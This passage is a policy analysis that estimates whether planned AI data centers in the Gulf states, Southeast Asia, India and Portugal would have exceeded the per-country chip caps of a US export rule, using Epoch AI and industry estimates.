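The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* covers two approvals from November 2025, one for G42 in the Emirates and one for Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each was for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s (Nvidia's server version of the B300), which alone is 2.7 times the rule's cap for a country.

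By the second quarter of 2026, each purchase would have fit within the limit of a national authorization. Humain would have had more trouble qualifying for one, given Saudi Arabia's reliance on Huawei.

Later stages would have needed more chips than a single authorization allowed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projected that the first 200 megawatts of OpenAI's Abu Dhabi site would start operating in December 2026, with computing power equivalent to 253,000 H100s. As of its November update, it had not confirmed any installed chips, and its latest satellite image was a year old. The estimate implies about 100,000 B300s, which is consistent with 200 megawatts if a 72-chip server draws about 140 kilowatts, a figure from the analyst firm TrendForce reported by The New Arab.

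100,000 × 60,000 = 6 billion TPP

That is 7.6 times the country cap and more than a national validated end user could have installed even in 2027. If G42 owns the chips, as Epoch thinks likely, it could have installed about 71,000 in December 2026 and 84,000 the following year. An American partner with a universal authorization would have had to own the rest.

The actual deal divided ownership similarly. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, the May 2025 agreement let G42 keep 20 percent of the chips, with the rest going to American companies. Under the 2025 rule, though, each American company could have placed only 7 percent of its own chips in the Emirates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A company that owned that many could have put up to 119,000 in Abu Dhabi.

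Even Microsoft might have had trouble staying within the 7 percent limit. It is adding 200 megawatts in the Emirates through the data-center company Khazna, according to Informa Connect. If it filled all of that with B300s, it would have about 5.5 billion TPP there. Microsoft would then need almost five million H100-equivalents worldwide to stay within the limit. The world total, across all owners, was a little over 15 million in January 2026.

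None of these limits applies now. The July 2026 exemption from chip licensing covers G42 and American companies in the Emirates, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

Saudi Arabia's plans are larger than anything known to be running there. RCR Wireless News' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* describes two sites of 100 megawatts each and a first batch of 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. That batch alone would have been well above the cap if the chips were B300s (1.1 billion TPP), but below it if they were B200s (650 million TPP).

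Humain later said its projects would use about 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Particle's *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* reports a site of more than 500 megawatts for xAI, enough for about 227,000 B300s. Those chips would total 13.6 billion TPP, almost three times what Humain could have installed under its own authorization in 2027. Splitting ownership with xAI would have allowed more chips, but not enough to fill the site.

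### Malaysia and Indonesia

Malaysia has the clearest case of installed chips above the cap. Epoch AI estimates that DayOne's campus in Johor grew from 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 282,000 in January 2026 and 584,000 in October. The first 34,000 would not have counted, because they were installed before 2025. If the later chips are B300s, as Epoch thinks, there would be about 217,000 of them, with a combined 13 billion TPP, more than 16 times the country cap. These estimates are uncertain, but not by nearly enough to bring the total under the cap. Epoch reports that about 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

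The campus's options under the rule would have depended on who owned its chips, and Epoch lists the owner as unknown. A single national validated end user could have installed only about a third of them by late 2026, while four companies with separate authorizations could have installed them all. Chinese owners would have faced a presumption of denial. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease much of DayOne's new capacity in Johor. If ByteDance leased only the building and brought its own chips, the rule would have shut it out. If it rented chips from an owner outside Tier 3, the rule would mostly have let it run models on them.

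New projects in Malaysia would have had more obvious routes to authorization. *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI agreed to use two planned data centers there owned by Firmus, an Australian company. Firmus comes from a Tier 1 country and could have sought universal status, but that would have helped little. If its fleet consisted of the 18,400 B300s in Melbourne, the 7 percent limit would have allowed it about 1,400 in Malaysia. A national authorization would have allowed 84,000 in 2027, or about 36,000 of the Rubin chips Firmus plans to use.

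Across the strait in Indonesia, one American-owned site is bigger than the country cap. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* estimates that it holds 84,000 H100-equivalents. Under universal status, with its 7 percent limit for any one Tier 2 country, Oracle would have needed about 1.2 million worldwide to keep that many there. The limit would have become much easier to meet as Oracle built at home, since its site in Abilene, Texas, went from no chips running in June 2025 to more than a million H100-equivalents by November 2026.

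### India, Singapore and Portugal

India had large plans but few AI chips when the rule was due to take effect. Takshashila Institution's *Building India's Data Centres* (2025) puts the country's data centers at 1.2 gigawatts in April 2025 and the largest one at about 5.8 megawatts that June. The second figure presumably covers only AI data centers. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 5.8 megawatts could power about 4,100 H100s, a twelfth of the country cap.

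That could change quickly. Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update* counts 322 megawatts of data centers of all kinds under construction. If buyers without validated status filled a tenth of that with B300s, they would exceed India's quota. It is hard to say whether they would have done so by late 2026, because India has no reliable national count of chips.

The largest Indian projects would have bypassed the country cap. Google and AdaniConneX plan a data center at Visakhapatnam, according to Business Today's *From Mumbai to Jamnagar, India's data centre map is rapidly expanding* (2026). Google could have used a universal authorization for chips it owned there. Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, would have needed national status for its proposed 3-gigawatt campus at Jamnagar. Even with that status, its 2027 quota would have covered only about 185 megawatts of B300s, or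 6 percent of the campus's proposed capacity.

In Singapore, electricity was the tighter limit at first. The government stopped approving new data centers in 2019, then allowed 80 megawatts for four of them and in 2024 promised another 300, according to CSIS. A full quota of H100s would have used 70 of those 380 megawatts, compared with 29 for B300s, so more efficient chips made it easier for Singapore to reach the cap without any new power supply.

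A single data center might have nearly filled Portugal's quota, although in early 2025 the country looked as if it would never fill it. The data center, at Sines, is owned by the British company Nscale and used by Microsoft, and it had about 32,000 H100-equivalents by April 2026, according to Epoch AI. If those are B300s, they come to about 760 million TPP, or 96 percent of Portugal's cap, so ordinary licenses would just have covered this first stage. Epoch expects the site to grow to 470,000 H100-equivalents by September 2027, which in B300s would be more than twice the quota for a national validated end user. Under the rule, Nscale could have finished it only with a partner that owned most of the chips, or by building across the border in Spain.
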